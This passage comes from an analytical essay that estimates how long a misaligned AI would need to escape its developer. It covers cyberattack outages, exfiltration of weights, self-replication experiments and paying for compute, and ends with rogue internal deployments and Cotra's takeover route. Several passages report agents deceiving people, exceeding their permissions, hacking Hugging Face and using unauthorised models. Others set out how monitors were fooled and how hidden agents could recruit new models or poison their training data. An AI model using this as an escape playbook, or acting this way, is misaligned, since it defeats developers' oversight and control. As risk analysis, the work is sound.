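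If that is roughly what happened, the cyberattack may have caused only minutes of the outage, and aircraft and bullets the rest. Minutes can be enough for helicopters approaching a known target. Montgomery thought it had probably taken months to find the cyber targets and then days to work on the physical ones, for a plan that took one night. An AI with no forces of its own could not shoot up a substation to extend the outage, so it would need tasks it could finish in the shorter time that a cyberattack alone provides.

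Caracas is also a poor guide to how long an outage would last on a stronger grid. Montgomery called its network "poorly defended, underfunded, under-resourced". A 2019 blackout hit between 18 and 23 Venezuelan states, and most experts blamed decaying infrastructure and a fire on the transmission lines, as RUSI noted. A grid that can fail this badly without an attack may also take longer to recover from one.

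### Repeated and simultaneous attacks by AI agents

Human teams planned the attacks described so far. AI agents might lengthen a disruption by attacking again whenever engineers restore the service, or by attacking so many places at once that repair crews cannot keep up. Gartzke's expectation of quick repair would then be less reassuring, because the repairs might not last.

How much repetition helps depends on what defenders learn. Suppose each outage lasts six hours, and the attacker has a fixed chance *p* of starting another as soon as it ends. The expected total is 6 ÷ (1 − *p*) hours:

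- With a 50 percent chance each time, it is 12 hours.
- With a 90 percent chance, it is 60 hours.
- With a 95 percent chance, it is 120 hours, or five days.

These chances are invented, and in practice they should fall as defenders close the routes the attacker has used. The Ukrainian operators recovered in 2015 by switching to manual operation and disconnecting the infected computers from the grid, according to Insurance Journal (2016). This also closed the attacker's routes in one step, because a remote attacker cannot reopen a switch that no computer controls. An AI would do better against services that people can no longer run by hand.

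The Record reported that Sandworm, the Russian group blamed for the 2015 and 2016 attacks, caused another outage in October 2022, at the same time as a missile strike. Because that attack came years after the earlier ones, the missile campaign is a better test of sustained pressure. Russian strikes made blackouts common in Ukraine in late 2022, mainly by hitting substations and large transformers, but the blackouts had eased by early 2023. Repeated attacks can keep a country short of power for months, but this campaign relied on destroying equipment that was hard to replace.

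Simultaneous attacks lengthen an outage when the victims depend on the same few repairers. If ten crews need two hours for each substation, they can restore 30 substations in six hours but need 60 hours for 300. Even a very large number of failures does not always create a queue for repairs. In the CrowdStrike accident, most organisations had their own staff to do the work. A judge should therefore ask both how many sites the AI can hit and how many share the same crews, spare parts or specialists.

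The best recent evidence that AI agents could attack many networks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier tests and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

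Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attempts on a thousand similar networks would cost about $168,000, so cost would do little to stop an AI with access to enough compute from attacking many at once.

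Progress was also quick. AISI first saw a model finish The Last Ones, a simulation of a small and weakly defended company network, in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of its 10 runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version finished it in 6 of 10 and also solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10. The industrial control simulation is closer to what an attack on a power grid would require.

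But breaking into a network does not by itself cause an outage, let alone a long one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching and responding. The test therefore could not show whether the models would avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage on a live network. A setup error also gave them more initial access than AISI intended, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, but this limitation matters less for a misaligned AI inside its developer's network, where filters meant for public users might not apply.

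AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. The results are good reason to doubt that future attackers will need the months of preparation that human teams needed. They are much weaker evidence about repair times, because a faster attacker delays a crew driving to a substation only if the attacker also creates more work for the crew or undoes its repairs.

Reports from real networks support this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC found that attackers' AI agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and are cheap to run in large numbers. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime.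 But the NCSC also said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

The NCSC added that the agents are noisy and so easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. Every renewed attack gives defenders another chance to notice an AI that wants to stay hidden. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

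Past cases remain useful for estimating how long the disruption from one attack lasts when people must do the repairs, but they are a poor guide to a campaign by thousands of agents because nobody has experienced one. Rovner made a similar point about war between great powers with advanced cyber forces, for which there is also little evidence from experience. A scenario that relies on such an AI campaign should include how often the AI renews its attacks, why defenders fail to block them and which repair crews run short. If the scenario also assumes a widespread outage, the AI may lose power and network connections it needs.

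### Who loses sight of the AI

An outage slows the people who could stop a misaligned AI only if it takes away something they need, such as the ability to see what the AI is doing, a way to talk to one another or access to the controls. These people might be the developer's security staff, engineers at a data centre or employees of a cloud company. Estimates of the window are often wrong because they treat every hour of an outage as an hour in which nobody can stop the AI.

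The Ukrainian operators lost their view of the grid in 2015. An American cyber officer who helped investigate said the attackers "sort of blinded them in every way possible", Insurance Journal reported. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* says the attackers also jammed the telephone line customers would have used to report the power cuts. Even so, staff restored power within hours because they knew where the substations were and could reach them. People whose screens have failed can still act if they know what to do and have another way to do it.

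The Viasat attack came closer to hitting the people an attacker would want to slow, because Ukraine's army used the network. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first described a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the army relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite link as a backup. In Germany, the attack cut off operators' remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept generating electricity. In a blackout, by contrast, many people lose power but nothing they would need to stop an AI.

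A blackout in the developer's home city might have little effect. Large data centres have backup generators, and an engineer in another country may be able to disconnect the AI's machines. During the outages at Colonial Pipeline and Jaguar Land Rover, the people responding knew about the attacks and brought in outside investigators.

An outage can nevertheless hamper the people trying to fix it. On 4 October 2021, a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The company's engineers lost both their normal remote access and their emergency network, and many of their internal tools stopped working. They had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed access to the equipment. An AI that caused a similar failure at its developer might gain hours. But if the failure also cut the data centres off from the internet,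 as this one did, the AI could not send its weights out.

The duration to estimate is how long the disruption leaves nobody with the information, authority and access needed to stop the AI. If the security team in one city loses its alerts and access for six hours, but a colleague abroad can still see the alerts and has the authority and access to shut the AI down, the outage gives the AI no extra time.

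## Estimating how long an AI needs to copy itself elsewhere

To escape, a misaligned AI has to reach the file that holds its weights, move it out of its developer's network, find a machine that can run it, and start a copy there. In published tests, agents moved a small model to a suitable machine and started it within an hour. For a large model whose developer keeps the weights secret, the first two steps are likely to take longest, because developers concentrate their defences on those steps.

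### Public and guarded weights

Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A copy of such an open-weight model on a customer's own computer is already outside the developer's control, because the developer cannot switch it off. Some of these models are now good at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete software exploits without human help. An agent running on GLM-5.3 could download a second copy of the model instead of stealing one.

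OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models in guarded data centres, and customers only exchange text with the models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hacking another company is not in itself an escape, because an agent can act on outside machines while its model stays on the developer's chips.

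### Reaching guarded weights

Nobody has published a measurement of how long an AI would take to get access to its own weights. Running on the weights does not give a model access to the file that contains them. An agent that works as a programmer inside the company might already have permission to use the machines that store the file, in which case this stage could take minutes. Otherwise, the agent has to break in or trick an employee.

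Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, published in May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls, many of them meant to prevent theft of the weights. One rule requires two people to authorise access, so an AI that took over a single employee's account would still need a second approval or a way around the system that enforces the rule. Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop sophisticated attackers without state backing.

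The estimate also depends on how many places hold the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay by a critic of the company, argues that Anthropic ships guarded Claude weights to many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. If so, an AI needs to find only one with weak protection.

In the Zero Energy test, the closest public evidence on speed, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took less than a day to compromise a network that no staff were watching. This makes it hard to assume that the break-in alone would take an AI months, although a rule requiring two people's approval is a different kind of obstacle. A scenario should specify what access the AI starts with, since this can change the estimate more than anything else.

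### Moving the weights

The transfer time is the file size divided by the connection speed. Connection speeds are measured in bits per second and a byte is eight bits, so one terabyte (10¹² bytes) is 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, and 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days, at 10 megabits (10⁷ bits) per second.

The table compares one terabyte, a round figure for the size of a large frontier model, with 119 gigabytes, the size of an open-weight model that researchers have used in copying experiments.

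| Connection speed | 119 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 26 hours | 9.3 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 1.6 minutes | 13 minutes |

Data centres often have connections faster than any of these, so the transfer might take only minutes if developers didn't cap outgoing data. Anthropic explained that the large size of its weights helps defenders, because a thief has to send an unusual amount of data, which security systems can notice and block. It called its caps preliminary and expected to lower them until stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network.

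A bandwidth cap also limits what an AI could gain from a disruption. During a six-hour outage, it could send a one-terabyte file at 1 gigabit per second with almost four hours to spare. At 10 megabits per second, it would send 27 gigabytes, less than 3 percent of the file. Distracting the security staff would not speed up the transfer unless the disruption also disabled the cap.

Developers cannot cap outgoing data below the amount their customers need. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's models send out a terabyte of text a day, that the cap is set at that amount, and that the AI's weights also take up a terabyte. If the AI used the whole allowance, it would finish copying itself in a day, but every customer would lose service and somebody would surely investigate. If it used 5 percent, it would need 20 days, and the extra traffic might pass for ordinary variation. The AI could also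 shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, which would shorten the transfer proportionally but usually make the copy less capable.

The AI could also start the transfer before the disruption and finish it afterward. An estimate should therefore compare the total transfer time with the time defenders need to detect it, and use the length of the disruption only if the AI has to send everything while defenders cannot see the transfer.

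### Starting a working copy

An AI agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of a model on another machine without human help. UK AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divides this into four abilities: obtaining the weights, running copies on new machines, obtaining money or compute, and keeping the copies running outside human control. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in 9 families.

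The models were good at ordering servers from cloud companies and handling cryptocurrency. They failed the identity check, and they struggled to set up lasting copies or get weights past realistic defences. AISI concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving rapidly. It tested the abilities separately, so a model that passed every task might still have failed to combine them. But the scores may also have understated the models' abilities, because some models refused tasks when they noticed that the setting was simulated, or reported success without doing anything.

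Pan, Dai and colleagues had already tried the combination. Their March 2025 paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported success with existing models. One, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series, succeeded in 70 percent of attempts, but it already had access to the target machine.

Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, also required the AI to break into the machine it would copy itself to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs. In the basic version, the researchers told an agent on one machine to take over a second one and set up a working model there. The second machine had suitable chips and ran a small web application, in which the researchers had planted one common, easily exploited type of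 weakness. The agent had to find the weakness, take control, transfer the weights, install the software that runs them and check that the copy answered.

The Qwen agents copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen's because their own are not publicly available (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). The table shows results for the basic version, excluding runs in which the agent refused the task.

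| Agent's model | Weights copied | Took control of the target | Started a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 of 36 runs | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 45 of 47 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 34 of 36 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
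| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The older Claude and GPT models nearly always took control of the machine, but they rarely got a copy running on it. Most of the improvement therefore came after the break-in, in transferring the files and getting the software to work. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures would reduce its success rate to 15 percent. It makes sense to leave refusals out when judging a misaligned AI, since such an AI would not refuse its own plan.

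The 81 percent figure for Opus 4.6 is how often it installed somebody else's model on a poorly protected machine. Opus did not have to reach or move its own guarded weights, which would probably have taken longer than everything it did in the test. A guarded AI might install an open-weight model as a substitute, but that model would not share the AI's goals unless the AI retrained it or gave it instructions that it followed. When a scenario describes a copy running on an outside server, it helps to check whether the copy is the AI itself or a substitute.

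Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. They also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada and let it continue alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and from there new copies were made in Finland and then India. Each machine had a different planted weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working.

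That is about 54 minutes a step, but the figure comes from one successful run, and failures make the average longer. If an agent succeeds in a third of its attempts and each attempt takes 50 minutes, each new copy takes two and a half hours on average.

### Finding a machine that can run the copy

Palisade gave the agents in its experiment a target in their prompts, so they did not have to find one. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that have suitable chips and are both reachable and vulnerable to attack. Their larger Qwen model needed two H100s, which are AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the smaller ones needed one. Just holding a terabyte of weights in memory would take at least 13 H100s, which would have to work together. An AI with money might rent chips instead of breaking into servers.

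Palisade also built a simulator to show how fast copies could multiply if targets never ran out. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulation, which used the times and success rates from the experiment, produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours with Opus. That is a doubling about every 53 minutes, starting from one copy. The researchers presented the result as an upper limit because the test machines had weak defences and the agents knew which ones to attack.

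Another reason to treat the 13,000 as a ceiling is that growth that fast requires the copies to be about as good at spreading as Opus. In the experiment, Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded in 19 percent of runs. If every copy tried once every 50 minutes and succeeded at that rate, one copy would grow to only about 11 in 12 hours (1.19¹⁴ ≈ 11).

A slower experiment gives a better idea of how long searching takes. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, meaning malware that copies itself from machine to machine, around an open-weight model that fits on one chip. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. The worm had to work out how to attack each machine, and it spread to an average of 20.4 machines per run, or about one every eight hours.

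Not all of those machines ran their own copy of the model. Devices without a suitable chip sent their queries to infected machines that had one, and would have been useless if those machines had gone offline. The researchers also gave the worm no means of hiding. Their result is therefore a rough guide to how fast such a worm might spread on a badly maintained network, but not to how long it would last once defenders started looking.

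Small models may not need specialised chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman studied whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. An open-weight model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed the whole process in simplified tests.

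*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that GLM-5.2 had to spread a model with 8 billion parameters across eight machines. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. The success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent when each generation passed its notes on fixing errors to the next, so an AI might speed up as it spreads. But GLM-5.2 was copying a much smaller model than itself, and the researchers had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

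An AI would also run very slowly on such devices. The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes by hand, and it produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 1,000 words an hour. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies on such devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month. They also predicted from past progress that small models would match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026. An AI that spread this way would be hard to shut down, but it would barely grow during a disruption lasting hours.

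### Objections from security experts

Security experts accept that the Palisade agents did what the paper describes, but many doubt the agents could do it elsewhere. Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to soft jelly (Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). Air and colleagues concede much of this criticism. Their targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and each application stored login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do.

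Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, raised a different objection in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. He said that copying a large language model takes far more resources than copying an ordinary worm, and he did not think a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could currently feasibly replicate itself. Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. The models in the experiment had copied themselves only because researchers told them to, and the experts worried more about criminals using AI agents than about an AI acting on its own.

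Palisade replies that the trend matters more than the present limits. Success with Claude models rose from 6 to 81 percent in under a year. Jeffrey Ladish, a co-author of the paper, warned that it may soon be impossible to stop a rogue AI, as Landymore also reported. The trend is good evidence that agents have become better at setting up models on unfamiliar machines. It is much weaker evidence about defended targets. Even the oldest Claude model broke into the test machine every time, so the experiment could not measure improvement at breaking in. The Zero Energy test provides only some of the missing evidence.

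The objection about size holds up better for guarded frontier models. However skilled the agent is, it still has to transfer a terabyte of weights and needs 13 chips to hold them. Suspicious network traffic is a less reliable safeguard because large model transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, as Air and colleagues point out. A transfer that would look strange at a bank might look normal inside an AI company, where a misaligned frontier model would probably start.

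## Estimating how long an AI needs to secure computing power and money

An AI that has just started a copy on an outside machine still needs lasting access to chips, electricity, a way to pay, and a host that keeps tolerating it before it has a secure foothold. Setting up a small model can take less than an hour. Securing these other things could take anywhere from minutes to years, depending mainly on where the chips come from and whether the AI can earn money.

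Banks and many cloud companies ask customers to prove their identity, which an AI cannot honestly do. Cryptocurrency avoids part of this problem, because whoever holds the secret key to a digital wallet controls the money in it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is virtually the same as acquiring resources, because people can easily exchange it for goods and services. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI agents could pay for their own operation, reports that some cloud companies and AI services already accept it. An AI without human helpers would have to buy from sellers like these.

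Electricity matters most to an AI that owns its chips, because the price of rented chips normally includes power. An H100 uses up to 700 watts. Sixteen of them need about 11 kilowatts before cooling, and an ordinary commercial building can supply that. Ten thousand need at least 7 megawatts, so somebody has to arrange an industrial power connection.

### Four sources of chips

An AI could rent chips, use them without permission, buy them through people or front companies, or take over those at the company that developed it. The times given below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured how long most of these routes take.

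| Source | Speed | Scale | How the AI loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | Hours for a few chips, longer for thousands | As many as its income pays for | It misses a payment or the host closes the account |
| Stolen | As soon as a break-in succeeds | Whatever the victim has | The owner notices the extra load or the bill |
| Bought through people or front companies | Weeks to months | Limited by capital and power supply | A helper gives it up or the authorities seize the chips |
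| Taken inside the developer | Minutes, with an employee's permissions | One copy at first, possibly far more later | The developer finds the unauthorised jobs and stops them |

Prices for the same chip vary widely. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), published by a company that rents out chips, lists rents from $2.20 to $12.29 an hour. An AI with enough money might still be unable to rent the chips it wants. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush to rent chips in 2026 and a 40 percent rise in H100 rents. A shortage would hardly affect an AI that wanted 16 chips, but one that wanted thousands would be bidding against AI companies.

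Attackers stole a key to METR's account for public AI models and used it for about three weeks, the security vendor GajShield reports. METR valued the usage at about $600,000, although it had received the credits free. That sum would rent roughly 540 H100s for three weeks at Spheron's lowest price. But the key only gave the attackers access to models running on the developers' machines, not chips on which to load a model of their own. An escaped AI could use a stolen key to have other models work for it, but it would still need chips to run on.

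Buying GPUs is slower than renting them and takes more money at the start. Spheron puts the price of one H100 at $25,000 to $35,000, so 16 would cost $400,000 to $560,000, not including the servers that hold them. Someone also has to sign for the delivery, install the machines and keep the site running. The advantage is that no cloud company could cancel the AI's account.

An AI would not have to pay to use its developer's chips. They are already installed and powered, and an agent working for an employee may have permission to start jobs on them. The AI may be able to get far more compute this way than it could buy outside, though using these chips would not count as an escape.

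### METR's 2024 model of rogue replication

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, describes how an AI outside its developer's control could grow from a few copies to a large population. In its scenario, a model gets out through theft, open release or its own escape. Agents running on it earn money, buy chips and start more copies. They spread the copies over many hidden clusters, which makes it hard for the authorities to shut them all down, and eventually there are enough copies to do serious damage. METR found no decisive barrier to this.

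In the model's main example, agents make money through business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment. METR estimated that capturing 5 percent of this market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR set its threshold for the agent population at the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. Renting that many at Spheron's lowest price would cost about $16 million a month, or $193 million a year, so the income could pay for the hardware. But the calculation assumes that agents reach the 5 percent share, and winning it from human criminals might be the hardest part.

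The model's authors disagreed about how serious the threat was, and METR later gave it lower priority. By autumn 2025, METR was planning to assess loss-of-control risk across the whole industry and had combined its research on autonomous abilities with its research on AI that automates AI development. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra, who studies loss-of-control threats at METR, gives a reason to look first at agents inside AI companies. Such an agent is close to a huge amount of compute and may need only an employee's login to use some of it, while an agent outside has to find or pay for every chip.

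AI companies have also changed their published frameworks. Air and colleagues note that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks listed autonomous replication as an ability the companies would track and guard against.

### What has changed since 2024

Agents have become much better at long technical tasks. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of dangers from AI, reported that GPT-5 succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It estimated that autonomous replication would require tasks lasting weeks. By spring 2026, METR had found agents finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check.

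Agents did much worse at making money. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a trial in which Opus 4.7 was given $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to earn as much as it could. It earned nothing in any of its four runs. Qu and colleagues cite a test of freelance work in which a leading agent completed 2.5 percent of projects to a professional standard. Their most successful example is an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

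These results provide little evidence about fraud, which the 2024 model relied on. They are also out of date, because companies have since released much stronger AI models. An estimate made now should allow for higher earnings, but anyone writing a scenario still has to specify what the AI sells or steals, and whom it sells to or steals from.

Agents have become cheaper to run, which makes it easier for an AI to pay for a small amount of computing power. Qu and colleagues treat an agent as self-funding once its expected income covers its operating costs, including the costs of failed attempts. They report that the inexpensive model MiniMax M2.5 can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $730 a month. An agent that earned $200 every week would make about $870 a month, just enough to run that model. A frontier model costs far more to run.

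### From monthly income to running copies

Suppose that an escaped AI has an income and rents all its chips. The example uses these assumptions:

- The AI earns $100,000 a month.
- It spends 80 percent of this on chips and the rest on fees, middlemen and failed attempts.
- An H100 costs $2.20 an hour, and a month has 730 hours.
- The weights take up one terabyte. Holding them takes at least 13 chips, so the AI rents two servers of eight chips each for every copy.
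- Hosts always have chips available, and nobody closes the AI's accounts.

One copy then costs 16 chips × $2.20 an hour × 730 hours, or about $25,700 a month. With $80,000 to spend on chips, the AI can run three copies. Each copy can work on many tasks at once, as a developer's servers handle many customers, so three copies might run dozens of agents.

The table changes one assumption at a time and counts only complete copies.

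| Assumption changed | Copies running |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Income of $870 a month, the blogging agent's rate | 0 |
| Income of $20 million a month, in the range of METR's fraud example | 622 |
| Rent of $12.29 an hour | 0 |
| A smaller model that fits on one chip | 49 |
| All income spent on chips | 3 |

Income affects the estimate most. The two incomes in the table differ by a factor of about 23,000, while the highest rent is less than six times the lowest and the larger model needs 16 times as many chips as the smaller one. At $20 million a month, the AI would rent 9,952 chips, almost exactly METR's threshold. Confidence that an AI could reach that threshold is therefore mostly confidence about its income.

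How fast the AI can grow depends on how much each copy earns. With a fifth of income going to other costs, a copy has to earn about $32,100 a month to pay for itself. If each copy earns $40,000 a month and the AI spends the surplus on more copies, the number of copies grows by about 25 percent a month, and going from three to 622 takes about two years. If each earns $64,000, the number nearly doubles every month and reaches 622 in about eight months. If each earns $30,000, the AI can't cover its costs and gradually has to shut copies down.

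Even the faster case is optimistic for the AI, because it assumes that the hundredth copy earns as much as the first and that renting thousands of chips doesn't raise their price. The AI would also lose copies along the way. According to Qu and colleagues, a group of agents persists if it starts new copies faster than others take them down. Defenders can stop the growth by removing about a fifth of the copies every month if each copy earns $40,000, or about half if each earns $64,000.

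A disruption lasting hours or days could help such an AI get its first chips. It would do almost nothing to help the AI earn money over the following months, and might well interrupt that income, since customers and fraud victims need working networks to pay.

### METR's assessment of rogue deployments inside AI companies

An AI that takes over its developer's chips would not first need to earn money to pay for computing power. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run a rogue deployment. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning they write before acting, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them. METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so.

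According to 80,000 Hours, the agents could take roughly as much compute as the employee they worked for, set up machines to run agents on it, and hide this from casual oversight. METR had also placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to act as a hostile Claude. Rein found that an agent might be able to launch a small, unmonitored setup with room for about one copy of an existing frontier model. The two-person rule still prevented free access to the weights file.

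METR found that agents had a motive to take computing power to complete their tasks, which is narrower than wanting power. Companies train agents to finish hard tasks and often limit the compute they may use, so an agent can gain by taking more. In one test, researchers told Opus 4.6 to use a particular model through an account that had run out of credit. It found a free model from someone else online and used that instead, although it had noted that this did not follow the instructions. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions on hard tasks, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

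Rein disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. The models were much worse at this than Rein. METR gave them 16 strategies that evaded the monitors and 16 that didn't, and the best internal models were barely better than chance at telling them apart. Some models tried to hide suspicious commands by encoding them, which made the commands more conspicuous. Anthropic would have caught Rein's attack almost immediately if it had monitored Rein's notes as it would a model's reasoning.

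Because of these weaknesses, METR judged that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust. Rein estimated that a misaligned Claude trying to do anything substantial would be caught within days, or at most weeks. In that time it might plant vulnerabilities to exploit later, but Anthropic would probably find and fix most of them.

METR's arrangement with the companies limited what it could publish. Any company could have left the project without the public knowing, and the companies could remove private information from the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important. These limits give little reason to doubt that small deployments were possible, since the companies had no incentive to have METR exaggerate that. They give more reason to doubt the reassuring half of the conclusion. Companies that did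 not take part may also have had weaker defences, and METR made its judgement before much stronger models came out.

### Cotra's route through the company

In August 2026, after helping to investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Cotra argued that a hidden deployment could grow into a takeover without leaving its developer's systems and without a blackout or other outside disruption. The deployment would stay hidden because AI companies already run enormous numbers of agents whose work nobody reads closely.

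Cotra's scenario begins with agents that have a task they can't complete honestly. They compromise enough of the company's systems to start new agents the way an employee would, but with the monitoring turned off. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 new agents, using a share of the company's compute too small to attract attention. Unlike the original agents, the new ones have no fixed budget or deadline, so they can spend all their time improving the group's position.

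Meanwhile, the company trains a new model every few weeks. The hidden agents contact each new model and tell it how to join them, or they tamper with its training data so it favours them from the start. Each more capable recruit makes the deployment larger and harder to find. The agents might also corrupt the AI tools that staff use for investigations. Those tools already make odd mistakes, so a mistake that protects the deployment might look like one of their usual errors.

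By then the company is handing most of its research to AI. Whoever controls the agents doing that research has great influence over the next models, which governments and armed forces increasingly depend on. At this point the route becomes the same as Christiano's scenario, in which people have already put AI systems in charge of the factories and weapons.

Cotra did not rule out that agents could already establish a covert, lasting deployment. If they couldn't, she thought it quite likely that they would be able to within six months, unless companies improved their security dramatically. She gave no date for a takeover and had a wide range of estimates for when AI would surpass human experts across the board.

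If she is right, the time an AI needs inside its developer is very different from the two years in the rental example. It could have its first chips within minutes and its first new recruit within weeks. But it would still need months or years for the company and the state to come to depend on it, and it would have to stay undetected throughout.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that basic engineering practice would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. In her view, talk of autonomous machines helps OpenAI by excusing the company and making its products look powerful. Venkatesh Rao describes a similar view among security sceptics, who blame a badly isolated test, exposed credentials and excessive privileges.

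Khlaaf's criticism weakens any claim that the agents were unstoppable. It weakens Cotra's argument less, because that argument already depends on how good the company's security is. A badly secured company can lose control of its compute whether or not its agents have intentions in any deep sense. But if ordinary precautions would have stopped the agents, companies may be able to prevent such a loss fairly cheaply, and Cotra's six-month forecast would be too pessimistic for those that do.

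There is weaker evidence that agents that cheat on a test would also preserve a secret organisation through several generations of models. The agents in July were trying to pass their tasks and took little account of how people might respond. Cotra points out that agents that obtained administrator access on 19 July acted so conspicuously that OpenAI's security staff quickly shut them down. She thinks this carelessness might easily disappear. The agents worked hard to fool an automated scorer because they expected one, and they might have worked as hard to fool human reviewers if they had expected them. That is a reasonable inference from their behaviour, but the agents she studied did not try to fool people.

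New models might also refuse to join, or report the invitation. One honest model could expose the whole deployment if staff took its report seriously. The July agents give little reason to expect such a report, since the few that considered telling a human decided against it. But they were working on the same kind of task and came from the same company, so a model with different training might act differently.

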